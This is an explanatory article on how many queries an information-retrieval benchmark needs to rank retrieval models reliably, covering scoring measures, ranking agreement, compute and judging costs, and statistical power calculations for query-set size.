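# How many queries a retrieval benchmark needs to rank models, and what keeping only the first ones can distort

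## What does it mean to rank retrieval models on a set of queries?

Information retrieval is the task of finding the texts in a large collection that answer a request, called a query. Web search engines do this, and so do chatbots that look up documents before answering. Researchers and companies compare retrieval models with benchmarks, which are fixed test sets where every model handles the same queries and receives a score for each. Sorting the models by their average scores gives a ranking. A full run can involve thousands of queries against millions of documents, so evaluators often run only some of the queries. Whether the shorter run still gives a usable ranking depends on how much the scores vary from one query to the next, and on what the ranking is for.

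### Documents, queries, judgments and models

*NeuCLIRBench* (Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrieval test collection as documents, queries and relevance judgments. A document can be anything from a tweet to a long news article. A query is one search request. TREC, a long-running series of evaluation campaigns with human assessors supplied by the US standards institute NIST, calls it a topic. A relevance judgment is a label that records whether, or how well, a document answers a query.

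Most of the models being compared are keyword models, embedding models or rerankers. Keyword models score a document by the words it shares with the query. The standard one is BM25, which weights each word using statistics of the collection. Keyword models miss documents that express the same idea in other words, a weakness that *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) calls the lexical gap. Embedding models turn the query and each document into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. The document vectors are computed only once, so each search takes fairly little computation. A reranker takes the top candidates from a keyword or embedding model, compares them with the query and reorders them. This is usually more accurate and much slower, and it cannot retrieve a document missing from the candidates.

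### Scoring one query

The usual score for a query is nDCG@10, normalized discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results. Thakur and colleagues chose it for all of BEIR, a collection of 18 retrieval datasets, because it works with yes/no judgments as well as graded ones. Each document in the top ten contributes its gain (its relevance label) divided by a discount that grows with its rank r:

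DCG@10 = sum over ranks 1 to 10 of gain(r) / log₂(r + 1)

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / (DCG@10 of the best possible order)

Suppose a query has two relevant documents, each with gain 1, and a model places them at ranks 1 and 4. The DCG is 1/log₂2 + 1/log₂5 = 1 + 0.431 = 1.431. The best possible order places them at ranks 1 and 2, which gives 1 + 0.631 = 1.631. The score is 1.431/1.631 = 0.88. If the model had placed them at ranks 2 and 5, the score would be 0.62, almost the same as the 0.61 it would get for placing one at rank 1 and the other outside the top ten.

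Two conventions matter when comparing published numbers. The first is how a label is converted to a gain. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) uses the label itself, while *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev, 2026) uses 2 to the power of the label, minus 1. Both give the same gains for yes/no labels, but a document of grade 3 has a gain of 3 under the first formula and 7 under the second. The other convention is that a document without a label has a gain of 0, as if an assessor had rejected it.

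### From query scores to a ranking

The scores in this table are invented. Each query has one relevant document, so its score depends only on that document's rank: 1.00 for rank 1, 0.63 for rank 2, 0.50 for rank 3, 0.43 for rank 4, 0.39 for rank 5, and 0 for anything below rank 10.

| Query | Keyword model | Embedding model | Reranker | Embedding minus keyword | Reranker minus embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
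| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.63 | −0.61 | +0.24 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | +0.63 | +0.37 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.07 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.486 | 0.504 | 0.626 | +0.018 | +0.122 |

The reranker ranks first, the embedding model second and the keyword model third. The last two columns show paired differences, which are one model's score minus another's on the same query. Each column's mean equals the difference between the two models' mean scores. Query difficulty varies far more than model quality here. The average score of a query ranges from 0 to 1.00, while the best and worst models are only 0.14 apart. Removing query 3 alone moves the keyword model from last place to first, with a mean of 0.61, ahead of the reranker at 0.53 and the embedding model at 0.47.

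Real benchmarks show the same pattern. The *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) reports results from a track on searching across languages. On one Persian topic, three quarters of the submitted result lists scored above 0.80 on nDCG@20, which looks at the top twenty results. On two topics with Chinese documents, every list scored zero, probably because the collection held nothing relevant. In *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*, Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025) ran 15 systems on the queries of two TREC tracks and on GPT-4's rewordings of them, then measured how much each factor contributed to the variance in nDCG@10. The topic had effect sizes of 0.73 and 0.77 in the two tracks, and the choice of system had 0.44 and 0.39, on a scale where 0.14 already counts as large.

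If difficulty were the whole story, it would do little harm to a comparison, because a hard query is hard for everyone. Voorhees, in *Using Replicates in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, writes the score of system j on topic i as

y(i, j) = μ + t(i) + s(j) + ts(i, j) + error

where μ is the overall mean, t(i) the effect of the topic, s(j) the effect of the system, and ts(i, j) their interaction, meaning how much better or worse this system does on this topic than the other terms predict. Subtract one system's score from another's on the same topic, and μ and t(i) cancel. The difference in system effects remains, which is what the evaluator wants to know, and so does the difference in interactions, which changes from topic to topic. Earlier work, according to Voorhees, found the topic, system and interaction effects all significant and large. Paired differences therefore remove shared difficulty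 and leave the disagreement between models about which queries are hard.

That disagreement can be considerable even between similar systems. On a Twitter search task in *OBLIQ-IR* (2026), adding a reranker to an embedding model raised the average score, but it helped on 93 queries and hurt on 76. *Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems Using Structural Equation Modelling* (2018) also cites a finding that query expansion, which adds words to a query, gets most of its average benefit from a few queries that improve greatly.

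Other queries contribute almost nothing to the ranking. Schmidt and colleagues compared 14 rerankers on NanoBEIR, a reduced version of BEIR, and found that on 45.6% of the queries all the rerankers scored 1, all scored 0, or at least half of the pairs of rerankers tied. Queries 1 and 5 in the table are examples. They make the query set larger and shrink every gap between mean scores, but they cannot change the order of the models.

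### How large query sets are, and how fully people label them

Some benchmarks have more than two hundred times as many queries as others. TREC collections tend to have about 50. The TREC Deep Learning track, which tests passage search on the web, had 43 queries in 2019, 54 in 2020 and 82 in its last year, according to *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025). BEIR's datasets have between 49 and 13,145 test queries. MS MARCO, a set of real Bing queries that many developers also train on, has 6,980 in its public development set.

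The next table takes query counts and relevant documents per query from Thakur and colleagues. Its judgments per query are the totals from *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), divided here by the number of queries. The last two columns match for MS MARCO because every label there marks a relevant passage.

| Dataset | Test queries | Judgments per query | Relevant documents per query |
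|---|---|---|---|
| Touché-2020 (arguments) | 49 | 45 | 19.0 |
| TREC-COVID (medical papers) | 50 | 1,327 | 493.5 |
| Robust04 (news) | 249 | 1,251 | 69.9 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 300 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 3,452 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| MS MARCO (web passages) | 6,980 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 7,405 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 10,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

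Densely judged query sets are small, mostly because judging takes so much labour. The large sets have sparse judgments, often a single known relevant document per query. At TREC, assessors read and grade every document in a pool of the top results from the submitted systems. For MS MARCO, a crowd worker saw up to ten passages retrieved by Bing, wrote an answer if the passages supported one, and marked the passages they had used. These marks became the relevance labels, and the work took an average of 2.5 minutes per query.

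Sparse labels miss many good passages. In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) took the 5,112 development queries for which a neural model had ranked an unlabelled passage first, and asked crowd workers to choose between that passage and the labelled one. The workers preferred the model's passage for 2,996 queries (59%), all of which had lowered the model's benchmark score.

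It is less clear how much missing labels disturb a ranking. Craswell and colleagues report that results on the sparse labels correlate well with results on NIST's much fuller judgments. In *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval* (2024), Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues built a dataset with nearly all relevant passages labelled, then hid most of the labels. One label per query was likely to rank two systems correctly when one was far ahead, but could mislead when they were close. Adding queries would not necessarily help, because missing labels can consistently put the same kind of model at a disadvantage. When Thakur and colleagues filled in missing judgments on TREC-COVID, the scores of models that do not rely on keywords rose significantly.

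BEIR's overall score weights its datasets equally, regardless of how many queries each has, so one Touché-2020 query counts about 200 times as much as one Quora query. If an evaluator cuts the same share of queries from every dataset, most of the work saved comes from the large datasets, but most of the added uncertainty in the overall score comes from the small ones.

### Measuring the agreement of two rankings

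An evaluator who runs only a query subset gets a second ranking and needs to know how well it matches the first. Kendall's τ compares the rankings pair by pair. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if C of them stand in the same order in both rankings and D in opposite order, then, leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The share of pairs in opposite order is (1 − τ)/2.

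Suppose the full query set ranks four models A, B, C, D and the subset ranks them B, A, C, D. Of the six pairs, five agree and one has swapped, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Here it is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. Squaring d gives large rank changes more weight. If D moves from last place to first and the others keep their order, τ is 0 and Spearman is −0.20.

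Researchers often treat two rankings as practically equivalent when τ is at least 0.90, and Alaofi and colleagues use that threshold. Their 15 systems form 105 pairs, so the threshold allows about five swaps. τ doesn't depend on where in the ranking the swaps occur. In the four-model example, swapping C and D would also have given 0.67, but the same model would have stayed first.

A high τ can also come largely from pairs of models that are easy to tell apart. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, compared two rankings of 75 systems, one from human judgments and one from a language model's. The study varied the labels rather than the queries, but τ is calculated the same way. Over all systems, τ was 0.89. Among the top 20 it was 0.51, with 24% of pairs swapped, and the system ranked first under the automatic judgments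 was fifth under the human ones.

### What the subset should reproduce, and for which queries

An evaluator may want the subset to reproduce the scores, the order or just the winner, and success at one does not guarantee the others. On queries 1 and 3 of the invented table, the keyword model averages 0.50, the embedding model 0.82 and the reranker 1.00. The order is right, but the reranker's true average is 0.63. Small errors in the scores can also change the order. The keyword and embedding models are only 0.018 apart on the full set, so errors of 0.01 in opposite directions would reverse them, even though errors that small would be harmless in a report of scores. Finding the winner takes few queries if one model is far ahead and can take many if several are nearly level at the top, regardless of how the lower-ranked models compare.

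A ranking can be meant to describe the full query set or the population behind it, the searches that people might make. If the target is the full set, the error from running only some of the queries disappears once every query has run. Voorhees describes topics as an assumed independent sample from "the universe of user questions", and on that view even a complete run of TREC-COVID is a sample of 50.

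Even very large query sets leave some of this second kind of error. MS MARCO has a hidden evaluation set of 6,837 queries from the same pool as its development set. Its leaderboard score is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first labelled passage, or 0 if that rank is below 10. Arabzadeh and colleagues report that an early baseline scored 0.165 on the development set and 0.167 on the evaluation set, while RocketQA, a later neural system, scored 0.426 and 0.439. RocketQA is far ahead on both sets, but its own score differs by 0.013 between them, so a system only 0.01 behind it would need closer comparison.

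The population that a query set represents is not always obvious. The MS MARCO queries come from the 10–20% of English Bing queries that a filter classified as answerable with a short passage. The 2023 Deep Learning track began with 700 queries and had 82 left after sampling and assessment, and assessors could reject a query for having too few or too many relevant results. Neither set represents web search in general, and a company's own users may enter different kinds of queries.

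The number of queries needed depends on both choices. This is why a figure such as 50 or 500 means little on its own, and why sample-size formulas require the size of the gap that matters and the spread of the paired differences. A team that wants to reproduce a leaderboard with fewer queries needs the order on the full query set, and each query it adds brings it closer to an exact answer. If a team is instead choosing a model for its own search service, it needs the winner on future queries, and even the benchmark's full query set may be too small to identify it.

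## What does cutting the query set save?

Dropping queries can save nearly all of an evaluation's computation or almost none of it, depending on the type of system. Embedding models use most of their computation to encode the documents, which they must do however few queries there are. Rerankers and search agents process each query separately, so their computation falls with the number of queries. Human relevance judgments are a separate expense that an evaluator pays once, whereas the computation must be repeated for every model tested.

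### What a run costs

For an embedding model,

cost of a run = D × c(doc) + Q × c(query)

where D is the number of documents, Q the number of queries, c(doc) the cost of encoding one document, and c(query) the cost of encoding one query and comparing its vector with the stored ones.

MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages and 6,980 development queries. Suppose that a GPU needs 1 millisecond per passage and 10 milliseconds per query. The passages then take 8,800 seconds and the queries 70. Keeping only 500 queries saves 65 seconds of a run that lasts almost two and a half hours. If the passage vectors are still on disk from an earlier run of the same model, the whole query set takes just over a minute, so there is little reason to cut it.

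A reranker's running time is Q × k × c(pair), where Q is the number of queries, k is the number of candidates per query, and c(pair) is the time it takes to score one query with one document. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a baseline that reranked 1,000 candidates per query with a 32-billion-parameter language model. With that many candidates, the 6,980 MS MARCO queries make 6.98 million pairs. If each pair takes 10 milliseconds, scoring them all takes 19.4 hours, while 500 queries would take 1.4 hours.

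A search agent is a language model that issues a search, reads the results and decides whether to search again. If it processes 200,000 tokens (word pieces) per query at $3 per million tokens, each query costs 60 cents.

| Model under test | 6,980 queries | 500 queries | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model, all passages encoded afresh | 2 h 28 min | 2 h 27 min | 0.7% |
| Reranker, 1,000 candidates per query | 19.4 h | 1.4 h | 93% |
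| Search agent | $4,188 | $300 | 93% |

Different unit costs would change the hours and dollars, but the embedding model's saving stays small as long as documents vastly outnumber queries.

### Fewer queries allow a smaller collection

Removing documents is the way to reduce the compute needed to evaluate embedding models, and a smaller query set makes this possible. Most documents in a large collection don't rank near the top for any test query. If the evaluator keeps only the top K documents for each of Q queries, the new collection holds at most Q × K documents, and fewer if the lists overlap.

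Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) used this method in *MMTEB*, a multilingual extension of MTEB, which is a benchmark of embedding models that covers classification and clustering as well as retrieval. They drew 1,000 queries at random from each retrieval dataset that had more than 1,000, then kept the top 250 documents per query, using rankings from BM25 and two embedding models. The largest datasets shrank from over 5 million documents to at most 250,000. At 1 millisecond per document, encoding time would fall from at least 83 minutes to about 4. If they had kept all 7,405 HotpotQA queries, 250 documents per query would have allowed up to 1.85 million documents.

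The English version of MTEB now runs much faster, but its smaller retrieval datasets explain only part of the drop in running time. According to Enevoldsen and colleagues, the first version took up to two days on one A100 GPU, even for moderately sized language models. The second took 3.11 hours for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.81 hours for a small one, both on a faster GPU, the H100. The second version also has about 40 tasks instead of 56, leaves out MS MARCO and Natural Questions, and uses a clustering procedure that ran 16 times faster on average in tests.

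Evaluators can also shrink a collection without dropping any queries, if the query set is already small. In *Corpus Subsampling*, Fröbe, Parry and colleagues did this for nine TREC tasks on four collections. They kept every document that appeared in the top 100 for any topic in any of the result lists that research groups had submitted to TREC. The largest collection, ClueWeb09, has a billion web pages, and encoding half of it with an efficient neural model takes 71 days on a V100, an older GPU. Subsampling reduced it to about 77,000 documents per task.

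To test the method, they treated one research group at a time as if it had never taken part. They removed the documents that only this group had contributed, then scored its systems on the smaller collection. With judgments filled in for the remaining unlabelled documents, the systems' ranking agreed with the ranking on the full collection at 0.83 to 0.99 on a variant of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to the top ranks. Agreement was much lower, at 0.50 or below, for collections made of relevant documents plus random ones. Random documents are too easy to reject, and on MS MARCO they inflated nDCG@10 by as much as 0.53.

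Fröbe and colleagues estimate that the smaller collections cut energy use more than a thousandfold on the largest corpora and about tenfold on small ones. The saving also depends on the number of queries. On Robust04, which has 249 topics and drew more submissions, the same rule kept about 161,000 of half a million documents. The method needs a varied set of earlier result lists, which a company's private collection usually lacks. It also doesn't reduce a reranker's work, because the reranker still scores k candidates for every query.

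### The price of human judgments

The work of judging grows with the number of queries and the number of documents judged per query. At the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR track, the technical-documents task ended with 71 topics averaging 350 judgments each, about 25,000 in all. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) reports that the organizers asked assessors to spend at most ten hours judging. Assessors ran out of time to judge seven topics. The organizers dropped another eight for having fewer than three relevant documents and sixteen for having too many. At the TREC 2025 RAG track, participants ran 105 queries, but NIST's assessors judged only 22, which they picked by preference. They had time to judge only three submissions per group on those 22.

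An organizer with a fixed number of assessor hours can judge many documents for each of a few queries, or a few documents for each of many queries. TREC's 2007 Million Query Track tested this choice on a large scale.

### The Million Query Track

The collection was GOV2, a 2004 crawl of 25 million documents from US government websites. The organizers drew 10,000 queries from the logs of a large search engine, choosing ones that had led to a click on a .gov page. They mixed in about 150 topics from an earlier TREC track. Of these, 149 had relevant documents and deep judgments, with 135,352 judgments in total. Ten groups ran all 10,000 queries and submitted 24 sets of results.

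In *Million Query Track 2007 Overview*, Allan, Carterette and colleagues describe how an assessor saw ten random queries, picked one, wrote down what would count as relevant, and judged at least 40 documents. The score was average precision. This takes the share of results that are relevant down to the rank of each relevant document, then averages those shares, counting 0 for each relevant document the system missed.

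With only 40 labels per query, it matters a great deal which documents are labelled, and the track used two methods to choose them. Minimal Test Collections (MTC) picks the document whose label would reveal most about which of two systems is better, so it skips documents that both systems rank alike. statAP draws documents at random, favouring those near the top of the submitted lists, and corrects for this by counting a relevant document with a one-in-five chance of selection as five.

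The first judging phase produced 69,730 judgments on 1,692 queries, about half as many judgments as the deep set has, spread over 11 times as many queries. In *Evaluation Over Thousands of Queries*, Carterette, Pavlu and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of the 24 runs. Kendall's τ with the deep ranking was 0.78 for MTC and 0.82 for statAP, and the two shallow rankings agreed with each other at 0.87. All three rankings sorted the runs into the same three groups. The leading runs were very close together, and each ranking put a different one first. On pairs where the deep set showed a statistically significant difference, the shallow methods agreed with it 92% and 94% of the time.

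A τ of about 0.8 is below the usual threshold of 0.90, but some of the gap may come from differences between the people judging. Allan and colleagues found a τ of only 0.80 between rankings based on judgments by NIST's assessors and rankings based on everyone else's. The deep set is also an imperfect standard, because its topics came from another source and some runs had retrieved many documents that nobody had judged for it. Carterette and colleagues treat it as a loose guide.

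They then worked out the cheapest mix of queries and judgments. The target was a τ of 0.90 with the ranking that MTC gave on 1,000 queries with 40 judgments each. Assessors had needed about 5 minutes to develop a query and 14 minutes to judge 40 documents, so

hours = Q × (5 + 0.35 × judgments per query) / 60

| Judgments per query | Queries needed | Total judgments | Assessor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
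| 10 | 600 | 6,000 | 85 |
| 20 | 250 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 40 | 200 | 8,000 | 63 |

The paper reports 44 hours for the middle row, but its formula gives 50. The first row is generous, because the average τ did not reach 0.90 until 900 queries, although at 600 it was within the margin of error. With 5 judgments per query, even 1,000 queries were not enough to reach 0.90.

Of these options, judging 20 documents for each of 250 queries took the least time. Developing a query takes as long as judging 14 documents, so using many queries with very few judgments each spends too much time on query development. Judging more documents per query helps little, since going from 20 to 40 reduces the number of queries needed by only 50. By the same formula, the 149 deeply judged topics would take about 800 hours.

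In a separate analysis of the same data, Carterette and colleagues found that it takes 152 queries with statAP, or 170 with MTC, for real differences between systems to account for 95% of the variance in mean scores. If only the variance that can change the systems' order is counted, it takes 85 queries with statAP and 40 with MTC.

These figures are probably too optimistic for comparing today's leading models. The 24 runs ranged from 0.03 to 0.32 in average precision on the deep set, so many pairs were easy to order. The target was also MTC's own ranking, so the table shows how quickly MTC reproduces that ranking. Shallow judgments are also hard to reuse. On the new queries, about 80 of a typical run's top 100 documents had no label. MTC and statAP estimate what is missing, but plain nDCG@10 does not, so it could underrate a new model that retrieves different documents.

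### Judgments by language models

Language models have made labels cheap enough to change the 2007 trade-off. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write three short programs for each query. The programs then graded all of that query's documents without further calls to the model. Writing them cost $0.17 to $0.49 per query at October 2026 prices, or $170 to $490 for 1,000 queries. At the 2007 pace, people would need 317 hours to judge 40 documents for each of those 1,000 queries.

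The programs became cheaper than having Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the documents itself once a query had more than about 200 to 350 documents, which implies that a direct judgment costs somewhere around a tenth of a cent. For 40 documents per query, asking the model directly is cheaper, so the programs are mainly useful for judging many documents per query.

On web-search passages from four years of the TREC Deep Learning track, the ranking of submitted runs based on the programs' labels agreed with the ranking based on human labels at a τ of 0.87 to 0.91. When the model was also given 16 human labels per query, τ rose to 0.93 or 0.94. But Agichtein and colleagues chose those 16 to cover every relevance grade, which an assessor with no existing labels could not do. For every automatic method they tested, agreement was lower among the ten best runs.

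More queries help with some of the errors in such labels, because errors that go in different directions on different queries partly cancel in the average. At the TREC 2025 RAG track, automatic judgments followed the human ranking of whole runs closely but were much noisier on individual queries. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier comparisons with the same pattern. Adding queries does not remove errors that consistently favour one kind of model, and the same is true of missing labels.

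The best-known error of this second kind is circularity, in which the same language model both ranks the documents and grades them. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) took the 60 best retrieval results from the TREC 2024 RAG track and used UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model for relevance labels, both to rerank them and to grade the reranked lists. The resulting scores were inflated compared with the 0.68 to 0.72 that the lists received on human labels, and the two sets of labels ordered the top systems differently. The experiment is an extreme case because it put the judge itself into every system. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) notes that many papers warn of circularity but few have measured it.

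*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) also raises the opposite concern, that a language model used as a judge may underrate a new kind of ranker that assesses relevance differently. According to work summarized in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), automatic judges often label an irrelevant passage "highly relevant" if the query is pasted into it, and small changes to the prompt can shift their grades.

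Human labels on part of the data can reveal such biases. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which is not about retrieval, shows how to calculate how many human labels a study still needs when model ratings supplement them. For a retrieval benchmark, this suggests labeling most of a large query set automatically and having assessors label a random part of it, especially queries on which the leading models disagree.

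### The cost of choosing the wrong model

A smaller query set makes it more likely that the worse of two models comes out ahead. For a search service, the expected loss is roughly

swap probability × difference in success rate × number of searches × cost of a failed search

Suppose one reranker satisfies 1% more of all searches than another, the service handles 10 million searches a year, and a failed search costs 5 cents. Choosing the worse reranker then costs $5,000 a year. In the earlier example, cutting the queries from 6,980 to 500 saved 18 GPU hours per reranker, or $108 for the two at $3 an hour. If the cut raises the swap probability from 1% to 10%, the expected loss grows by $450 a year, which is more than the cut saves. For two search agents with the same gap and the same risk, the cut saves $7,776, so the shorter run is clearly worth it.

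The swap probability is highest when two models are nearly equal, which is also when a mistake costs least. If the rerankers differed by 0.1%, the wrong choice would cost $500 a year, so a 20-point rise in the swap probability would add $100 to the expected annual cost. Benchmark scores only roughly indicate the size of such a gap, because a difference of 0.01 in nDCG@10 does not translate directly into satisfied searches.

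If a team picks the wrong embedding model, replacing it means encoding the whole collection again, since vectors from different models are not comparable. For 100 million documents at 20 milliseconds each, that takes 23 days on one GPU. Replacing a reranker requires no re-encoding, so a team can more easily choose one from a quick comparison and revise the choice once real searches come in.

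## How many queries does it take to tell two models apart?

Detecting a gap of 0.05 in mean nDCG@10 between two models takes about 200 queries, and detecting a gap of 0.01 takes about 4,900. Both figures assume that the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.25. The number needed also depends on the score used, how many models the evaluator compares, and whether the result has to hold for the full query set or for future searches.

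### The standard error of a mean difference

Suppose an evaluator draws n queries at random and records the paired difference between two models on each. Let σ be the standard deviation of these differences, which measures how widely they spread around their mean. The variance, σ², adds up over independent queries, so the sum of n differences has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The square root is the standard error of the mean difference:

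standard error = σ / √n

With σ = 0.25, 100 queries give a standard error of 0.025, and halving it takes 400 queries. In about 95% of random samples, the observed mean is within 1.96 standard errors of the true mean, or ±0.049 for 100 queries.

Pairing helps because it makes σ smaller. If the scores of models A and B have standard deviations σ(A) and σ(B) and correlation ρ, then

σ² = σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρ σ(A) σ(B)

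When the same queries are hard for both models, ρ is higher and the last term removes more variance. If each model ran on its own sample of queries, that term would be zero. In the invented five-query table, the difference between the reranker and the embedding model has a standard error of 0.08 with pairing and 0.25 without, so an unpaired comparison would need ten times as many queries. The keyword and embedding models' scores are less correlated, so pairing them only halves the number of queries needed.

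*Likert or Not* (2025) describes independent queries as a standard modelling assumption in retrieval research. The assumption fails when a benchmark has several queries about the same document, because a model that handles the document badly may fail on all of them. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) therefore estimates its uncertainty by resampling whole documents along with their queries. If 1,000 queries come in groups of ten per document, and the differences between two models' scores correlate at 0.1 within a group, the queries provide about as much information as 530 independent ones.

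For a benchmark that averages K datasets equally, as BEIR does, the standard error is (1/K) × √(sum of σ²/n over the datasets). With σ = 0.25 and two datasets of 50 and 10,000 queries, the standard error is 0.018, and nearly all of it comes from the smaller dataset.

### From the standard error to a number of queries

The null hypothesis of a significance test is that the two models have the same true mean. The p-value is the probability of a mean difference at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis holds. At the usual 5% level, the observed difference is significant if it is more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero.

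If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test will miss it half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. To detect the gap 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Sakai (2015), in *Topic set size design*, gives the resulting sample size for a paired t test as approximately

n ≈ ((z(α/2) + z(power)) / effect size)² + z(α/2)² / 2

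Here α is the accepted risk of declaring a difference between equal models. When α is 5%, z(α/2) is 1.960, and for 80% power, z(power) is 0.842. The effect size is the smallest gap worth detecting, divided by σ. The last term adds about two queries when α is 5%, because the test has to estimate σ from the same sample.

For an effect size of 0.5, the formula gives (2.802/0.5)² + 1.92 = 33.3. Sakai then checks the nearby whole numbers. With 33 topics the power is 79.5%, just short of the target, and with 34 it is 80.8%, so 34 topics are needed.

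The next table applies the formula to nDCG@10, with rounded results.

| True gap | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.30 | σ = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 51 | 72 | 117 |
| 0.05 | 73 | 199 | 279 | 460 |
| 0.02 | 440 | 1,230 | 1,730 | 2,860 |
| 0.01 | 1,770 | 4,910 | 6,920 | 11,400 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of queries needed, and so does doubling σ. Just picking the better model by its higher score takes far fewer queries. With 199 queries and a true gap of 0.05, the worse model would score higher in only about one sample in 400.

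### How large is σ in practice?

The σ of 0.25 is an assumption, not a measurement on current models. The last two columns come from older data. Sakai estimated the topic-to-topic variance of a single system's nDCG@10 as 0.0729 for news search and 0.0441 for web search, using systems submitted to TREC in 2003–2004 and 2011–2012 respectively. He doubled these to estimate the variance of the difference between two systems, which gives σ = 0.38 and 0.30. Doubling ignores the correlation between systems, and he accepted the overestimate because he preferred too many topics to too few. A σ of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 0.57 on the news data and 0.29 on the web data, so it is plausible for two systems that partly agree about which queries are hard.

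*Rank-Deviation Quality* (2026) measured how often tests on samples of 100 queries could separate 66 pairs of systems. The median power was only 0.21 and 0.23 for two versions of nDCG. Solving the formula for effect size gives about 0.12, so the median pair would need 500 to 600 queries for 80% power.

σ belongs to a pair of models, so a benchmark has no single value of it. *Query Expansion Should Be Coordinated* (2026) compares one method with two baselines. Its nDCG@10 gains are 0.0175, with a 95% interval from 0.0111 to 0.0238, and 0.0075, with an interval from 0.0036 to 0.0116. A 95% interval is about 3.92σ/√n wide. If both comparisons used the same queries, σ was therefore 1.6 times as large for the first baseline as for the second, and matching the second interval's precision would take 2.5 times as many queries.

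A reader can use the same relation to recover σ from any paper that gives an interval and a query count. Some papers also report Cohen's d_z, the mean paired difference divided by its standard deviation, so dividing the mean difference by d_z gives σ. *Generated Query Expansion Still Helps Strong Sparse Retrieval* (2026) reports d_z for three test sets. If σ were 0.25 on all of them, the smallest gaps the study could reliably detect would be about 0.10 on TREC-COVID (50 queries), 0.04 on NFCorpus (323 queries), and 0.02 on SciDocs (1,000 queries). An improvement of 0.03 that reached significance only on SciDocs might be just as real on the other two.

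### Why researchers have asked for 150 topics or more

Retrieval researchers worried about small query sets long before embedding models. Sakai quotes a 1975 report in which Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen judged fewer than 75 topics to be of no real value, 250 minimally acceptable, and more than 1,000 necessary for some purposes. TREC settled on about 50 topics.

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Statistical power in retrieval experimentation*, used power analysis to propose adding judged topics one at a time and re-estimating the variance until the experiment had enough power. According to Roitero, Culpepper and colleagues in *Fewer Topics?*, the 2008 study concluded that distinguishing systems takes nearly 150 topics. Dinçer (2013), in *Design of information retrieval experiments*, reports that it also found 50 topics could reliably detect only true differences of 0.06 to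 0.08 in average precision. By the square-root rule, 150 topics would lower that threshold to roughly 0.035 to 0.046, but a gap of 0.01 would still need roughly 1,800 to 3,200 topics. So 150 is a sensible minimum for moderate gaps, but far too few for the small gaps at the top of many leaderboards.

In a later position paper, *Principles for Robust Evaluation Infrastructure* (2011), Zobel, Webber and colleagues wrote that even a hundred queries are almost certainly too few to detect a small but reliable improvement. They suspected that TREC's small query sets had held research back because researchers could not show that such improvements were significant. They also noted that the major search companies had test collections with several thousand queries.

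Sakai reached similar conclusions from his higher estimates of variance. He calculated that detecting a gap of 0.05 in nDCG@10 between two systems requires 279 topics for web search and 460 for news. Roitero and colleagues cite his later work as calling for at least about 200 topics.

Dinçer's own figures seem to require far fewer topics. He found that, on average, 50 topics are enough to call an observed difference of 0.035 in mean average precision significant. But his calculation has no term for power, so researchers can use it to judge a difference they have already observed, but not to plan how many topics they need to be likely to detect a real one. At the 5% level, leaving out the power term cuts the required number by about half. The number also varied widely around his average, from 10 to 722 topics depending on the pair of systems.

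### Noisier measures need more queries

The required number of queries grows with the square of σ, so the choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of models. For a gap of 0.05 in web search, Sakai calculated that 279 topics are needed with nDCG@10 and 544 with normalised expected reciprocal rank (nERR). nERR gives a relevant document less credit when other relevant documents rank above it, so a score depends on very few documents and can change sharply when one of them moves.

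Reciprocal rank, the measure on the MS MARCO leaderboard, has the same weakness. If the only relevant document slips from rank 1 to rank 2, reciprocal rank falls from 1.00 to 0.50, while nDCG@10 falls to 0.63. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, found that differences in reciprocal rank, and in the share of relevant documents among the top ten, had two to four times the standard deviation of differences in other measures. Detecting a gap of the same size would take 4 to 16 times as many queries. But the same two models can be further apart on a noisier measure, so the fair comparison is between effect sizes.

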